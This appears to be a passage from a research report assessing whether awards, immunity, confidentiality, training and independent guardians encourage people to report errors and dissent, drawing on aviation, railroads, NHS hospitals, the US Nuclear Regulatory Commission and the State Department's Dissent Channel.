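Advocates of rewarding candour often tell two stories. In one, a Redstone missile went out of control in a test in the 1950s. An engineer told Wernher von Braun, who led its development, that he might have caused a short circuit while preparing it. He was right, and his admission saved the team from an unnecessary redesign. Von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne. The story appears to come from a 1956 article on teamwork that von Braun wrote for the magazine *Missiles and Rockets*.

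In the other story, a sailor on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the planes already in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day they commended him at a ceremony on the deck. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm told this story in a 1995 article about how organisations avoid failure. Both stories later spread through the work of Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents.

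These stories show that a leader can respond well to unwelcome news, and they give other leaders an example to follow, but they can't establish that the next engineer or sailor was more likely to admit a mistake. People also repeat them because they ended well, and von Braun had an obvious reason to tell one in which he behaved generously.

The sailor's story is the more useful of the two because his officers disrupted flight operations because of his report before they praised him. Anyone on the ship could see that the report had mattered. But both men were reporting hazards they had created themselves rather than dissenting.

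### Immunity, confidentiality, feedback and praise

The aviation system shows that a scheme can get a huge number of reports without prizes. Prizes might still add something, and we can't tell the effect of immunity from that of confidentiality, because reporters have always had both. The railroads allow a slightly better comparison. All four sites offered immunity and confidentiality, but results were good only where unions helped carry out the changes and managers settled disputes about discipline without destroying trust. Workers also told Ranney and colleagues that without feedback they weren't sure their reports mattered, and that hearing what had changed led them to give more detail. Four sites support only a tentative conclusion, but immunity seems to encourage reporting, and feedback and visible action seem to help make the reports useful.

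Confidentiality makes feedback harder. Once NASA has returned the ID strip, it can't tell a pilot what came of her report, so she has to look in a newsletter or a database. The tracking numbers at M.D. Anderson, mentioned earlier, are one solution. Confidentiality also delays reports. NASA holds each railroad report for at least 30 days so that managers can't easily identify the sender, although it can pass on an urgent warning within about five days. A 30-day wait would be too long for an engineer whose company is launching a model in two weeks.

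Public praise conflicts with confidentiality even more directly, because a scheme can't publicly thank a reporter whose name it has destroyed. An organisation could ask reporters whether they want public thanks, but it would have to keep their names, and some people will then decide not to report. It could instead praise the report without naming the reporter, as *CALLBACK* in effect does when it prints an anonymous pilot's account for thousands of others to learn from. Colleagues would then see that the organisation welcomes such reports, but they wouldn't learn whether the reporter had kept their job.

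Multer and colleagues found that confidentiality was a weakness at smaller railroads. Similarly, if only three people at an AI developer know that a safety test was flawed, removing the reporter's name does very little to hide who filed the report.

Immunity is also much harder to offer to dissenters. The FAA can waive a suspension because it is a formal penalty that only the FAA can impose. An engineer who objects to a launch has usually broken no rule, so there is no penalty to waive. He fears informal retaliation, which a waiver can't prevent.

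## Training and support for speaking up in health care

Informal retaliation is hard to prevent with a rule, so many hospitals have tried to support staff who need to speak up. Some teach staff how to challenge a colleague, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England gives staff an independent person to go to. These efforts are closer to dissent than good-catch awards are, because they often involve confronting a person and not just filling in a form.

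Staff sometimes file a report to avoid confronting a colleague. According to *South Korean Nurses' Experiences of Speaking up for Patient Safety*, nurses mostly relied on the official reporting system in situations that called for speaking up directly. A report filed afterward may protect later patients, but it comes too late to stop a surgeon from making a mistake.

### Does training change what people do?

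O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, found 14 attempts, published between 1999 and 2018, to improve speaking up or "psychological safety" in health care. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as questioning a colleague. Most of the attempts used simulations, videos, case studies or workshops, and the results were mixed.

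In only four of the 14 did researchers watch how participants behaved in a staged situation.

| Who took part | What researchers watched for | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiology residents | Challenges to a surgeon, nurse or anesthesiologist | Improved, but less than the researchers had expected |
| Practising anesthesiologists | Challenges to a surgeon, nurse or anesthesiologist | No significant difference |
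| Interns | Speaking up in exercises with simulated patients | No significant improvement |
| Neonatal resuscitation teams | Questions, shared information and assertiveness | More than in the control group |

The clearest success was with the resuscitation teams, but it is probably the least like dissent, because asking questions and sharing information mostly helps a team do what its leader already wants. The anesthesiology residents knew they would get chances to practise speaking up, so their study tested their ability to do so more than their willingness.

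The other ten studies relied mainly on questionnaires, interviews, participants' opinions or hospital records. After one course, 78% of participants believed they were better able to question people in authority, and near misses and serious events needing a full investigation fell sharply. After another course, reports of unprofessional behaviour rose for three years. O'Donovan and McAuliffe present the fall and the rise as encouraging but, as with good catches, the counts alone can't show whether safety or behaviour improved.

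A more positive review of 11 studies, summarised by PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, found that training significantly improved nurses' speaking-up behaviour but not their attitudes or confidence. If so, asking staff whether they feel more confident may be the wrong way to judge a course.

Stated willingness to speak up can also rise without a clear gain in psychological safety. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* describes a randomised trial of hygiene training in Switzerland. The 54 operating-room staff who trained in a simulation reported more willingness to speak up than the 31 who watched a video, but neither kind of training significantly improved psychological safety.

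A newer approach changes the routine of an operation instead of the staff's skills. *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, published in 2026, evaluated structured briefings that surgical teams began holding during operations. Scrub technicians, anesthesia providers and circulators (staff who work outside the sterile area) then rated speaking up as easier than before. Residents' ratings, which were already high, didn't change. Anesthesia providers and circulators found it harder to speak up during difficult operations, which is probably when a warning matters most. The researchers compared periods before and after the change without a separate control group, and the ratings don't show whether anyone spoke up more.

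### Silence in a simulated operation

Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2016) ran a stricter test in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*. Between 2008 and 2011 they randomised 71 practising anesthesiologists from five Boston institutions who were attending a mandatory crisis management course. Thirty-five had a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, and the other 36 had it afterwards.

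The trial's registration, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, describes a workshop that covered the reasons for speaking up, ways to phrase a concern and a simple framework for raising one, followed by role-play. The control group had a session on cardiopulmonary resuscitation first. During the operation, the surgeon fell asleep, a nurse turned on a speakerphone at a bad moment, and a fellow anesthesiologist ordered the wrong treatment for air that had entered the patient's veins.

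Trained participants were not significantly more likely to speak up in any of the three events. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only 25% of participants challenged the colleague who gave the wrong order. But the trial was small. If 25% of untrained doctors would speak up, training would have to raise that to about 57% for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

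The silence is more informative than the comparison between the groups. Three-quarters of the participants didn't challenge their colleague, even though he or she was another anesthesiologist, not a boss, and could do little in a simulation to damage anyone's career. Some may have behaved differently because they knew the patient wasn't real, but the result suggests that people can stay silent even when retaliation is unlikely.

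In discussions afterwards, the obstacles participants mentioned most often were uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience and expected repercussions. They said familiarity could also help, as could being certain of the consequences and getting a second opinion.

An award doesn't help employees work out whether their concerns are right. An engineer who suspects that a safety test is flawed may keep quiet because a more experienced colleague seems satisfied, even if the engineer isn't afraid of the chief executive. Being able to consult a knowledgeable person in private would probably help that engineer more than an award would.

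Raemer and colleagues concluded that education alone had been ineffective. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* describes a simpler way for nursing staff to escalate concerns and reaches a similar conclusion about communication training. It also warns that some staff may not speak up even in hospitals that have taken a strong stance against retaliation.

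### More reports from Dutch residents

Training may work better when staff only have to file a report. In *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, Jansma, Wagner and colleagues (2011) studied a course at a large teaching hospital in the Netherlands. Forty-four of the hospital's roughly 130 residents attended for one full day and two half-days over three months. They practised working out why incidents happen, and each got ten pocket-sized cards for recording incidents at work. A similar hospital with about 90 residents was the comparison. Jansma and colleagues did not choose the hospital or the participants at random.

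The hospitals' own reporting systems recorded these numbers of reports by residents:

| Period | Hospital with the course | Comparison hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months before the first course | 19 | 10 |
| Eight months after it began | 44 | 7 |
| Next eight months | Increase remained stable | 0 |

Over the first eight months, reports at the first hospital rose to 2.3 times their earlier level, while reports at the comparison hospital fell by 30%. This is a 3.3-fold increase relative to the comparison hospital. But the counts are small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.1 to 10, and it would be wider still if a few residents filed most of the reports.

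The comparison hospital's 90 residents reported no incidents in eight months, though some almost certainly occurred. The residents may have lost interest in the reporting system or left the reporting to nurses. Whatever the reason, this hospital is an unreliable guide to what would have happened at the other one without the course. The hospital with the course was also paying more attention to safety in general at the time.

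In questionnaires, participants who had already been reporting said they reported more after the course, but the number of participants who reported anything did not significantly increase. The course therefore fails the third of the five tests, at least among those who took it. In the hospital's records, residents who hadn't attended also filed more reports. Jansma and colleagues think trained coworkers may have influenced these residents, which would be a useful effect on onlookers, but the wider safety drive could also explain the increase.

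The cards show that noticing incidents was not the main problem. Between the first and second course meetings, 36 participants filled in 165 cards, while all the residents in the hospital filed only 44 official reports in eight months. The cards were part of the coursework and fitted in a pocket, so the residents had a reason to use them and could do so easily. Almost all of them thought reporting was important before the course began, and most intended to do it, but these intentions did not predict who reported.

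Reports increased without any prize, as they did among the pediatric residents in California. There is less evidence on the quality of the reports, since the Dutch researchers did not say whether the additional official reports concerned anything serious. *Educational Interventions Affecting Medication Error Reporting by Healthcare Professionals* (2026), a systematic review, calls for randomised trials of whether education improves the quality of such reports. It also says staff need continued reminders to keep up their performance.

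### Someone independent to go to

The NHS has tried giving staff support at the moment they want to speak up. More than 1,500 Freedom to Speak Up Guardians work in hospitals and other health organisations in England. A guardian hears concerns in confidence, makes sure someone responds, supports and thanks the person who spoke up, and checks that they get feedback. Guardians can also bypass managers when raising a concern. The original plan, quoted by Martin and colleagues, promised "access to anyone in the organisation, including the chief executive", or to someone outside if necessary.

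The National Guardian's Office, which supported the guardians, published yearly figures in *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026). "Detriment" is the official word for what this report calls retaliation, and the last column covers only people who gave feedback.

| Year | Cases | Involving patient safety or quality | Involving perceived detriment | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 32.0% | 5.1% | – |
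| 2018/19 | 12,244 | 28.8% | 4.6% | – |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 23.0% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | 18.0% | 3.1% | 84.6% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 18.8% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | 19.4% | 4.0% | 83.2% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 18.7% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 17.8% | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 17.5% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

Cases rose more than fivefold in eight years, partly because more kinds of organisation sent in figures. But cases at NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, also more than doubled between 2019/20 and 2025/26. The share of cases about patient safety fell by nearly half, though their number almost tripled, from 2,266 to 6,618. Most cases are now about colleagues' behaviour or staff safety and wellbeing.

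A rise in guardian cases is even harder to interpret than a rise in near-miss reports. People often go to a guardian because another route has failed or feels closed. If nurses stopped trusting their managers and took the same concerns to a guardian instead, cases would rise without anyone becoming more willing to speak up.

The 2.9% figure does not measure the risk of retaliation either. A guardian may never hear about a poor review that arrives a year later, and people who have left may not report it. Some who complain may be wrong about why they lost a shift or a promotion. The figures also lack a comparison with similar colleagues who kept quiet.

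Only about 27% of cases in 2025/26 produced feedback. Among those who gave it, the share who would speak up again has fallen by nearly ten points since 2019/20. The share answering "no" rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%, while the share answering "I don't know" rose from 6.5% to 14.3%. Most of that increase came in 2025/26, when a new records system may have affected the answers. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) described the 74.1% who would speak up again in the first half of that year as evidence of "sustained confidence", which is generous given the trend.

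According to the same annual report, the 2025 NHS staff survey's score for raising concerns fell from 6.45 to 6.37, its lowest in five years. Staff were much more likely to feel safe speaking up than to expect it to have any effect.

| Type of concern | Felt safe raising it | Believed the organisation would act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

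In the NHS, the belief that speaking up is futile therefore seems to be a more common obstacle than fear, as it was in the larger surveys of other workplaces. A guardian can take a worker's concern to the chief executive but can't make the chief executive agree with it. The survey doesn't show that guardians have failed, because most staff have never used one and confidence might have fallen further without them. Every trust was supposed to have a guardian, so there is no obvious comparison group.

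In an independent study, *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (2022), Jones, Maben and colleagues interviewed 87 guardians and studied six trusts in depth, with 116 further interviews. Many guardians lacked the time to respond properly to concerns or to learn from the patterns in them. The researchers concluded that "guardian" was a name for several different jobs, so comparing guardians' effectiveness would mean little without accounting for those differences. They also warned that the people they interviewed may have been unusually favourable to the scheme.

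### Closing the national office

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended that health organisations take over the responsibilities of the National Guardian's Office, with NHS England doing the remaining national work. The office closed at the end of June 2026. The government said it still supported the scheme, and trusts must still have guardians, so the closure was not a finding that guardians don't work.

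Under the changes NHS England set out in *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, it now provides the basic training, answers guardians' questions and collects the data, while each organisation publishes its own guardian's contact details. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, checks the arrangements at trusts. The office's independent reviews of particular groups and organisations have stopped. Many of those NHS England consulted felt these reviews had not had the intended impact, though they still wanted some way to learn from concerns nationally.

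Some people thought the move to NHS England would bring more authority, while others worried that guardians would be reluctant to approach a regulator for advice. Organisations, rather than guardians, are now responsible for submitting the figures, which gives an organisation with embarrassing figures more control over them.

The effect of the closure will be hard to judge. NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up data collection* (2026), a guide to recording cases, was published on 23 July, but the national figures for 2026/27 cover only trusts and the boards that plan local services. Organisations other than trusts supplied 11% of cases in 2025/26, and many of these will no longer be counted. The next total could therefore fall even if staff are just as willing to speak up.

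### Training the people who have to listen

If staff doubt that anyone will act, the problem is how listeners respond, and teaching staff to speak more skilfully does not address it. Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods (2018), in *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*, interviewed 51 people, mostly senior leaders of English health organisations. The interviewees recognised that new procedures would not be enough and that the culture had to change too.

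Small differences in a leader's behaviour may affect how safe people feel. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a study in which anesthesia teams discussing a simulated emergency felt less safe when the person leading the discussion made negative judgements. Cheney's *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance* reports an experiment in which anesthesiology residents who dealt with an actor playing an impatient surgeon during a simulated haemorrhage performed worse than a control group. The experiment did not test whether the residents were less willing to challenge the surgeon.

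An award is meant to show staff that senior people approve of speaking up, and two of the reviewed studies tested something close to this. In one, nurses watched videos of senior staff saying that they expected nurses to speak up and would support them. The nurses' scores on a speaking-up survey improved, while a control group's did not. But the nurses had also discussed what held them back and planned how to overcome it, so the videos may not have caused the improvement. In the other study, interns watched senior doctors describe their own struggles to be assertive as interns. Researchers then observed the interns in exercises and found no significant improvement.

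Nobody in either video had to give anything up, so the videos were weak evidence of how a leader would react to dissent. An award on its own is weak evidence for the same reason. A video of a surgeon explaining why he had cancelled an operation after a nurse objected would be more convincing, especially if the nurse still worked at the hospital.

Some hospital leaders have had training in how to respond when staff speak up. *Improving Employee Voice About Transgressive or Disruptive Behavior* (Dixon-Woods, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) is a case study of an effort to get staff to speak up about colleagues' bad behaviour. According to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, leaders there learned how to encourage staff to speak and how to hold difficult conversations, and became more willing to take concerns seriously. The NHS survey seems to call for this sort of intervention, but a single case can't separate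 the effect of the training from the effects of everything else the organisation did. None of the 14 studies in the review trained managers to listen and then counted how often their own staff challenged them.

Even a good listener may have limited influence if the wider organisation does not normally share decisions. In another of the reviewed studies, a researcher led meetings of two new project teams in the same supportive style. One team became psychologically safe and began to share power, but the other never fully did. The researcher attributed the difference to whether the organisation normally shared decisions and whether the same people kept attending.

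## Awards for official dissent at the US nuclear regulator and State Department

American diplomats and staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear power plants and radioactive materials, can win awards for opposing their own institution's decisions. Managers give the awards at the NRC, while diplomats get theirs from a professional association that has no say in their promotions. Both groups also have an official procedure for dissent, which usually leaves a written record of the objection.

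### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

The NRC created its Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) process in about 1976, apparently because some of its staff were raising technical concerns in public, according to a history compiled by NRC. Employees and contractors can use it to challenge a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. Under the directive issued by NRC (2023), a case goes through these steps:

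1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor, which should be enough in most cases. If it isn't, the employee files a form. A manager can agree to act as a surrogate for the employee.
2. The program's manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement assign the case to a senior official, such as the head of an office or region.
3. Together with the employee, they set up a panel of staff who know the subject. The panel reviews the objection and makes recommendations.
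4. The senior official sends the employee a written decision with reasons, and sets dates for any follow-up work. The target is 135 business days, or 27 weeks.
5. The employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff, or in some cases to the commissioners. The target for an appeal is another 77 business days.
6. The agency can publish the records after checking what it is able to release. Summaries of public cases appear in a weekly report.

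The panel members who hear the dissenter were outside the original argument, but they are NRC employees and only advise. A case with an appeal takes about ten months even if everyone meets the time targets.

That is too slow for a disagreement about a nearly finished document, so in 2006 the agency added the non-concurrence process. According to NRC (2014), it is for employees who helped write or review a document and have a concern about it. The objection goes up the chain of managers who must approve the document, before they decide.

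Managers must consider recognising people whose dissent improved an outcome or made some other valuable contribution. Managers judge which dissent was valuable, though they may have opposed it. The 2023 directive is a little broader. It says managers should also consider recognising a DPO that "contributes to a positive environment for raising differing views", which could include one from someone who lost the argument.

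From 2008 the agency also had an NRC Team Player award, which the executive director presented to people who encouraged diverse views. In 2016 it became an award for living up to the agency's mission, values and principles in general, so colleagues can now infer less from a win about how managers regard dissent.

### Six awards among nine dissenters

In a 2014 blog post, the NRC described a survey of staff who had filed differing professional opinions (DPOs). Staff had filed 28 DPOs since 2004, and 12 of the filers still worked at the agency. Nine of the 12 replied, and six said they had received a Team Player award or a "Special Act" award. The agency had therefore honoured between half and three-quarters of the remaining filers, depending on whether the three who didn't reply had also received awards. That is a much higher rate than a token annual prize would produce.

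All nine said management had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and seven said the DPO process had added value to the final decision. But the agency asked only people who had filed a DPO and stayed, so the results exclude anyone who left because filing ruined their prospects and anyone who decided not to file.

Some of the nine also thought they had been penalized for dissenting. Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear safety campaigner at the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained a leaked page of results that listed consequences including reassignment, exclusion from work activities and a poor performance review. The figures on it were 11% and 22%. Lochbaum (2018) points out in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that one or two people out of nine would produce these percentages. Awards and penalties can therefore occur in the same small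 group, and perhaps go to the same person, since one manager may nominate a dissenter for an award while another writes the performance review.

In the next survey, which covered cases closed from 2014 to 2016, every figure on the leaked page was 0% or 100%. Lochbaum notes that this could mean only one person replied. The page shows only that whoever replied reported negative consequences, including being passed over for career opportunities.

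### Where the 75% comes from

The results for non-concurrence look far worse. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, 75% of respondents to a 2013 survey reported poor performance reviews after objecting. 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed promotions because they had objected, and 25% reported verbal abuse.

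The agency's own 2018 study of reprisal discusses the same survey, but the public version can't be used to check the 75%. The NRC first withheld the study in full, then released it with the percentages, the number of people surveyed and the response rates blacked out. The agency explained in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) that the groups were small and some dissenters' names were already public, so the figures might reveal who had said what. Lochbaum called this reason bogus because the answers were anonymous. But the agency had a point, since answers from a very small group can be traced to individuals even without names.

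The study shows that the survey measured people's belief that using the process had hurt their reviews. Nobody compared their ratings with those of similar colleagues. The agency's inspector general had looked at actual ratings in 2010 and found several cases in which someone's score fell in the period immediately after a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the objection had caused the lower score.

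The published percentages also give a clue to the missing numbers. A group of eight could produce 75% (six people), 63% (five) and 25% (two). But Government Executive also reported that 32% of participants thought their views had been fully considered, which would require a group of at least 19 (six people). If all these figures came from a single group, it would need at least 56 people, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's description of the survey pools as small.

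A more likely explanation is that fewer people answered the question about consequences than answered the rest of the survey. The 2013 survey offered only a list of bad consequences to tick. In 2016 the agency added a yes-or-no question about whether anything bad had happened. People who had suffered no consequences may have skipped the 2013 list, and the percentages may describe only those who ticked something. If six of eight people who ticked something reported poor reviews, and at least 19 people took the survey, then at most 32% of all participants reported them. This is an inference from rounded figures and could be wrong. Even so, the 75% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a dissenter at the NRC gets a bad review.

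| | DPO survey | Non-concurrence survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who replied | 9 of the 12 filers still employed | Number withheld |
| Thought their views were fully considered | 7 of 9 (78%) | 32% |
| Reported a poor performance review | Apparently 1 or 2 of 9 | 75%, perhaps 6 of 8 |
| Said they received an award | 6 of 9 (67%) | No figure published |

Awards may not explain how the DPO filers fared, because these filers also had a panel, a written decision and a right of appeal, and they were a different set of people. Objecting to a document on a manager's desk delays that manager's work, whereas a DPO often concerns a position adopted some time ago. The gap in the second row suggests that the panel might matter a good deal, because that row measures how carefully the agency considered the objection, which has no direct connection to awards.

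Nuke Power Talk's *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014) defends the process. It argues that unhappy people are the most likely to answer such a survey, and that the agency's original decision should usually survive a review because several specialists have already worked on it. Both points are reasonable, but the post also concedes that a manager might, even unintentionally, be especially critical of a dissenter in a performance appraisal.

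### What the rest of the staff think

Most NRC employees will never file a DPO, so their views are the better guide to whether honouring dissenters encourages others to dissent. In 1994, 25% of staff thought the climate for using the DPO process was favourable, and 40% thought it wasn't. Some called filing a DPO "suicidal to your career". Later surveys, most of which the 2018 study summarises, asked broader questions.

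| Staff who agreed | Earlier survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up most of the time | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| Truth can go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |
| Would be willing to use the dissent processes | 69% (2012) | About 62% |
| Employees are positively recognised for raising concerns | – | 58% |

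The 2012 figure for willingness comes from Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin’ at the NRC*.

The first two rows show big improvements, but neither measure had changed significantly since 2009. The Team Player award began in 2008, so the climate stayed flat for most of the time the award recognized open debate, and willingness to use the formal processes fell slightly near the end of that period. The award may have prevented a larger fall, but the surveys show no sign that it persuaded more people to dissent.

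About 15% of staff in 2015 said they would not use the processes, and 82% of those, or roughly one in eight of all staff, cited fear of negative consequences. Respondents could tick several reasons, including that management would not consider their concerns fairly, so this doesn't show that fear matters more than futility. In the 2012 survey, 18% thought that filing a DPO could affect career development and 46% didn't know. By 2015, according to the study, about a third thought the processes harmed careers and about half didn't know.

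That uncertainty is understandable when only two or three people a year file a DPO. With so few cases, one story about a dissenter can also have a large influence. In 2015, 20% of employees had heard within the past year of someone who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view. According to the study, such stories can become "office lore" even when the dissenter is mistaken about what happened. An award could give colleagues a competing story, but only if they hear about it and the winner's career goes well afterwards.

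The NRC would probably worry about these numbers at a company it regulates. When 20% or more of a nuclear site's workers fear retaliation, the agency has historically treated this as something that may need management's attention, and the study estimates that about 20% of NRC staff believed speaking up could lead to reprisal. The Union of Concerned Scientists compares the agency's results with those at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that the NRC kept shut until 2004 partly because of its safety culture. There, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management. The comparison is rough because the questions were different.

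The 2018 study ended with nine ideas for managers to consider. One was an annual Meritorious Service Award for supporting an environment in which people can raise concerns, modelled on an existing award for equal opportunity. Another was a panel to review proposed personnel actions before they took effect. In the study's example, a supervisor wants to lower an employee's communication rating because her non-concurrence was badly written. The panel would check whether her other writing was also poor, and might advise against the change. Such a review would protect her more directly than an award would. Some members of the group that produced the ideas thought the panel was unnecessary.

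The study also found that the agency had no specific procedure for investigating reprisals against dissenters, and that its staff did not know how many complaints there had been, though their best estimate was five in three years. The agency has since adopted a policy on claims of retaliation for raising safety concerns, which the 2023 directive cites.

### New pressure on the NRC since 2025

The commissioners' own jobs have become less secure. ProPublica reported that President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 after Hanson spoke about the importance of the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Between January 2025 and February 2026, 443 people left the agency and 57 joined. An engineer deciding whether to dissent will probably pay more attention to these events than to an award from the executive director.

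NRC employees have also lost, at least for now, a union contract that barred retaliation against anyone who used the agency's dissent processes. Talking Points Memo's *nuclear regulatory commission terminates union agreement* reports that the NRC ended the contract, citing a presidential order of March 2025, and that the dispute was heading to court. The agency's own directives still prohibited reprisals, but employees lost a way to enforce that ban without relying on management.

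In March 2026 the NRC revised its dissent program to shorten each case, as part of a wider effort to license reactors faster (Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026)). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended that the agency keep matching its response to the safety significance of each objection. A quicker answer could help dissenters, since a reply after ten months may come too late to matter, but it could also mean a less thorough review. Comparing the share of objections that led to changes before and after the revision would help show which happened.

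In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), members of Congress Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and DPO about its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, with management's response to each. The overhaul includes 27 new rules, one of which would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Dissenters who lose inside the agency might therefore still influence the outcome, because outsiders can ask about their written objections. But some employees may be less willing to write an objection if they expect politicians to read it.

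### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department opened its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that employees who disagreed with foreign policy could tell the department's leaders without resigning or going to the press. An employee sends a message to the Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the secretary of state. Under the department's rules, that office acknowledges the message within two working days, passes it to senior officials and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid retaliation. The channel has no panel like the NRC's and no appeal. Messages are supposed to stay inside the government.

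Diplomats have not used the channel often. A commonly cited count is 123 messages in roughly its first 40 years, about three a year. Some more recent messages have attracted a great many signatures.

| Year | What the message opposed | Signatories | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | US silence on Pakistani army killings in what is now Bangladesh | 20 | The US went on supporting Pakistan's government |
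| 2016 | Limited US action against Syria's government | 51 | President Obama did not order the strikes they wanted |
| 2017 | A ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries | About 1,000 | Courts blocked it, and the government issued revised versions |
| 2021 | Slow preparation for the collapse of Afghanistan's government | 23 | Evacuation flights began that month, but Kabul fell in August |
| 2025 | The dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) | More than 700 | The government closed the agency |

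These are famous cases, and a quiet message about a minor policy might have had a better chance of succeeding. The signatures are also a poor measure of how safe diplomats felt. In 2017 the White House press secretary said that diplomats who objected to the travel ban should get with the programme or leave. The roughly 1,000 people who signed probably did so because they felt strongly about the ban and because it is hard to punish so many people at once.

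A committee of the House of Representatives demanded a copy of the 2021 message from staff at the embassy in Kabul. Secretary of State Antony Blinken resisted, arguing that employees would stop using the channel if they thought their messages would become public. In 2023 he let committee members read a version with the names removed. That seems a sensible compromise, and it might also work for the NRC's records, though colleagues can often guess who wrote a technical objection.

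### Awards from other diplomats

The awards for dissent are separate from the Dissent Channel. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), a professional association and union, has given them since 1968. There is one each for junior, mid-career and senior officers, and one for specialists such as security or medical staff. They honour people who challenged policy or practice from within the system. Winners don't need to have used the channel or changed anyone's mind.

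In some years AFSA has given no award in one or more of its dissent categories. This could mean that fewer people dissented, that people were afraid to be nominated or that nobody got round to nominating them. Withholding awards does make them more credible as a sign of merit, because an organisation that had to choose a winner every year would sometimes have to choose someone less brave.

Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, sent the 1971 message about Pakistan. AFSA gave him its award for senior officers that year. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had Blood removed from his post. He spent the next few years in a personnel job in Washington. He later held senior positions at embassies but never became an ambassador. His colleagues' admiration was evidently sincere, but it did not protect him from Nixon and Kissinger, whose policy he had attacked.

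AFSA's 2025 winners included ten officers who had opposed the closing of USAID. One of them said that they had feared losing their jobs, "and then we did". The government dismissed nearly all of the agency's staff, including people who had said nothing, so the job losses don't show that the ten were punished for dissenting. The prospect of mass dismissal may even have made dissent a little easier. Under the decision rule used earlier, only losses that a person could avoid by keeping quiet matter. An officer whose job is likely to disappear anyway has less to lose by objecting, though it could still hurt their references and chance of being rehired.

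### Willingness, decisions and careers

There is no good evidence that either set of awards made other people more willing to dissent. The NRC asked its staff about their willingness to dissent, but never separated those who knew of an award from those who didn't. The evidence on diplomats is mostly anecdotal. Brady Kiesling shared an AFSA award in 1994 for opposing US inaction in Bosnia, and in 2003 he resigned in protest at the coming invasion of Iraq. But like Achiam, he had shown he was willing to object before he received an award.

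Nuke Power Talk reports that non-concurrences have led the NRC to change direction, and most of the DPO filers in the survey thought the process had helped. These results came from the review, since the award is given afterwards. At the State Department, the dissenters in the best-known cases mostly failed to change the decision.

Blood's career shows that an award from colleagues does little to protect a dissenter from a president. An award from managers should offer more protection, because it commits at least some of them to a favourable view of the dissenter. Yet an NRC spokesman who wanted to show that objecting need not end badly could cite only the head of the agency's risk analysis division, who still had his job a few months after filing a non-concurrence. He was a senior manager himself, and a few months is too short to tell whether objecting hurt his career.

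Defenders of these awards can answer that they shouldn't be judged this way. Most dissenters lose, and many of them should, because the official position is often correct. If an organisation thanks only those who win, employees will learn to object only when they are sure of winning, and an engineer who is 30% sure that something is badly wrong will stay quiet. Honouring someone who lost shows that objecting was part of the job, not disloyalty. AFSA's awards do this better than the NRC's, which mostly reward dissent that managers found useful.

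An independent award can also survive a hostile leader. AFSA could honour the ten USAID officers in 2025, when no secretary of state would have done so. New diplomats who read about Blood learn that their profession admires what he did, even though the president at the time did not. The American library in Dhaka was named after him more than 30 years after his telegram. If norms depend partly on what people expect their colleagues to approve of, a yearly reminder that colleagues admire dissent may preserve the norm until a more tolerant leader arrives.

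This argument is plausible but hard to test. People remember Blood because he was proved right, so the stories that keep the norm alive may suggest that dissent is only for those who turn out to be right. The stories also show how dissenters can suffer for speaking up. Someone who hears a winner say "and then we did" may leave the ceremony less inclined to dissent, even while respecting dissenters more.

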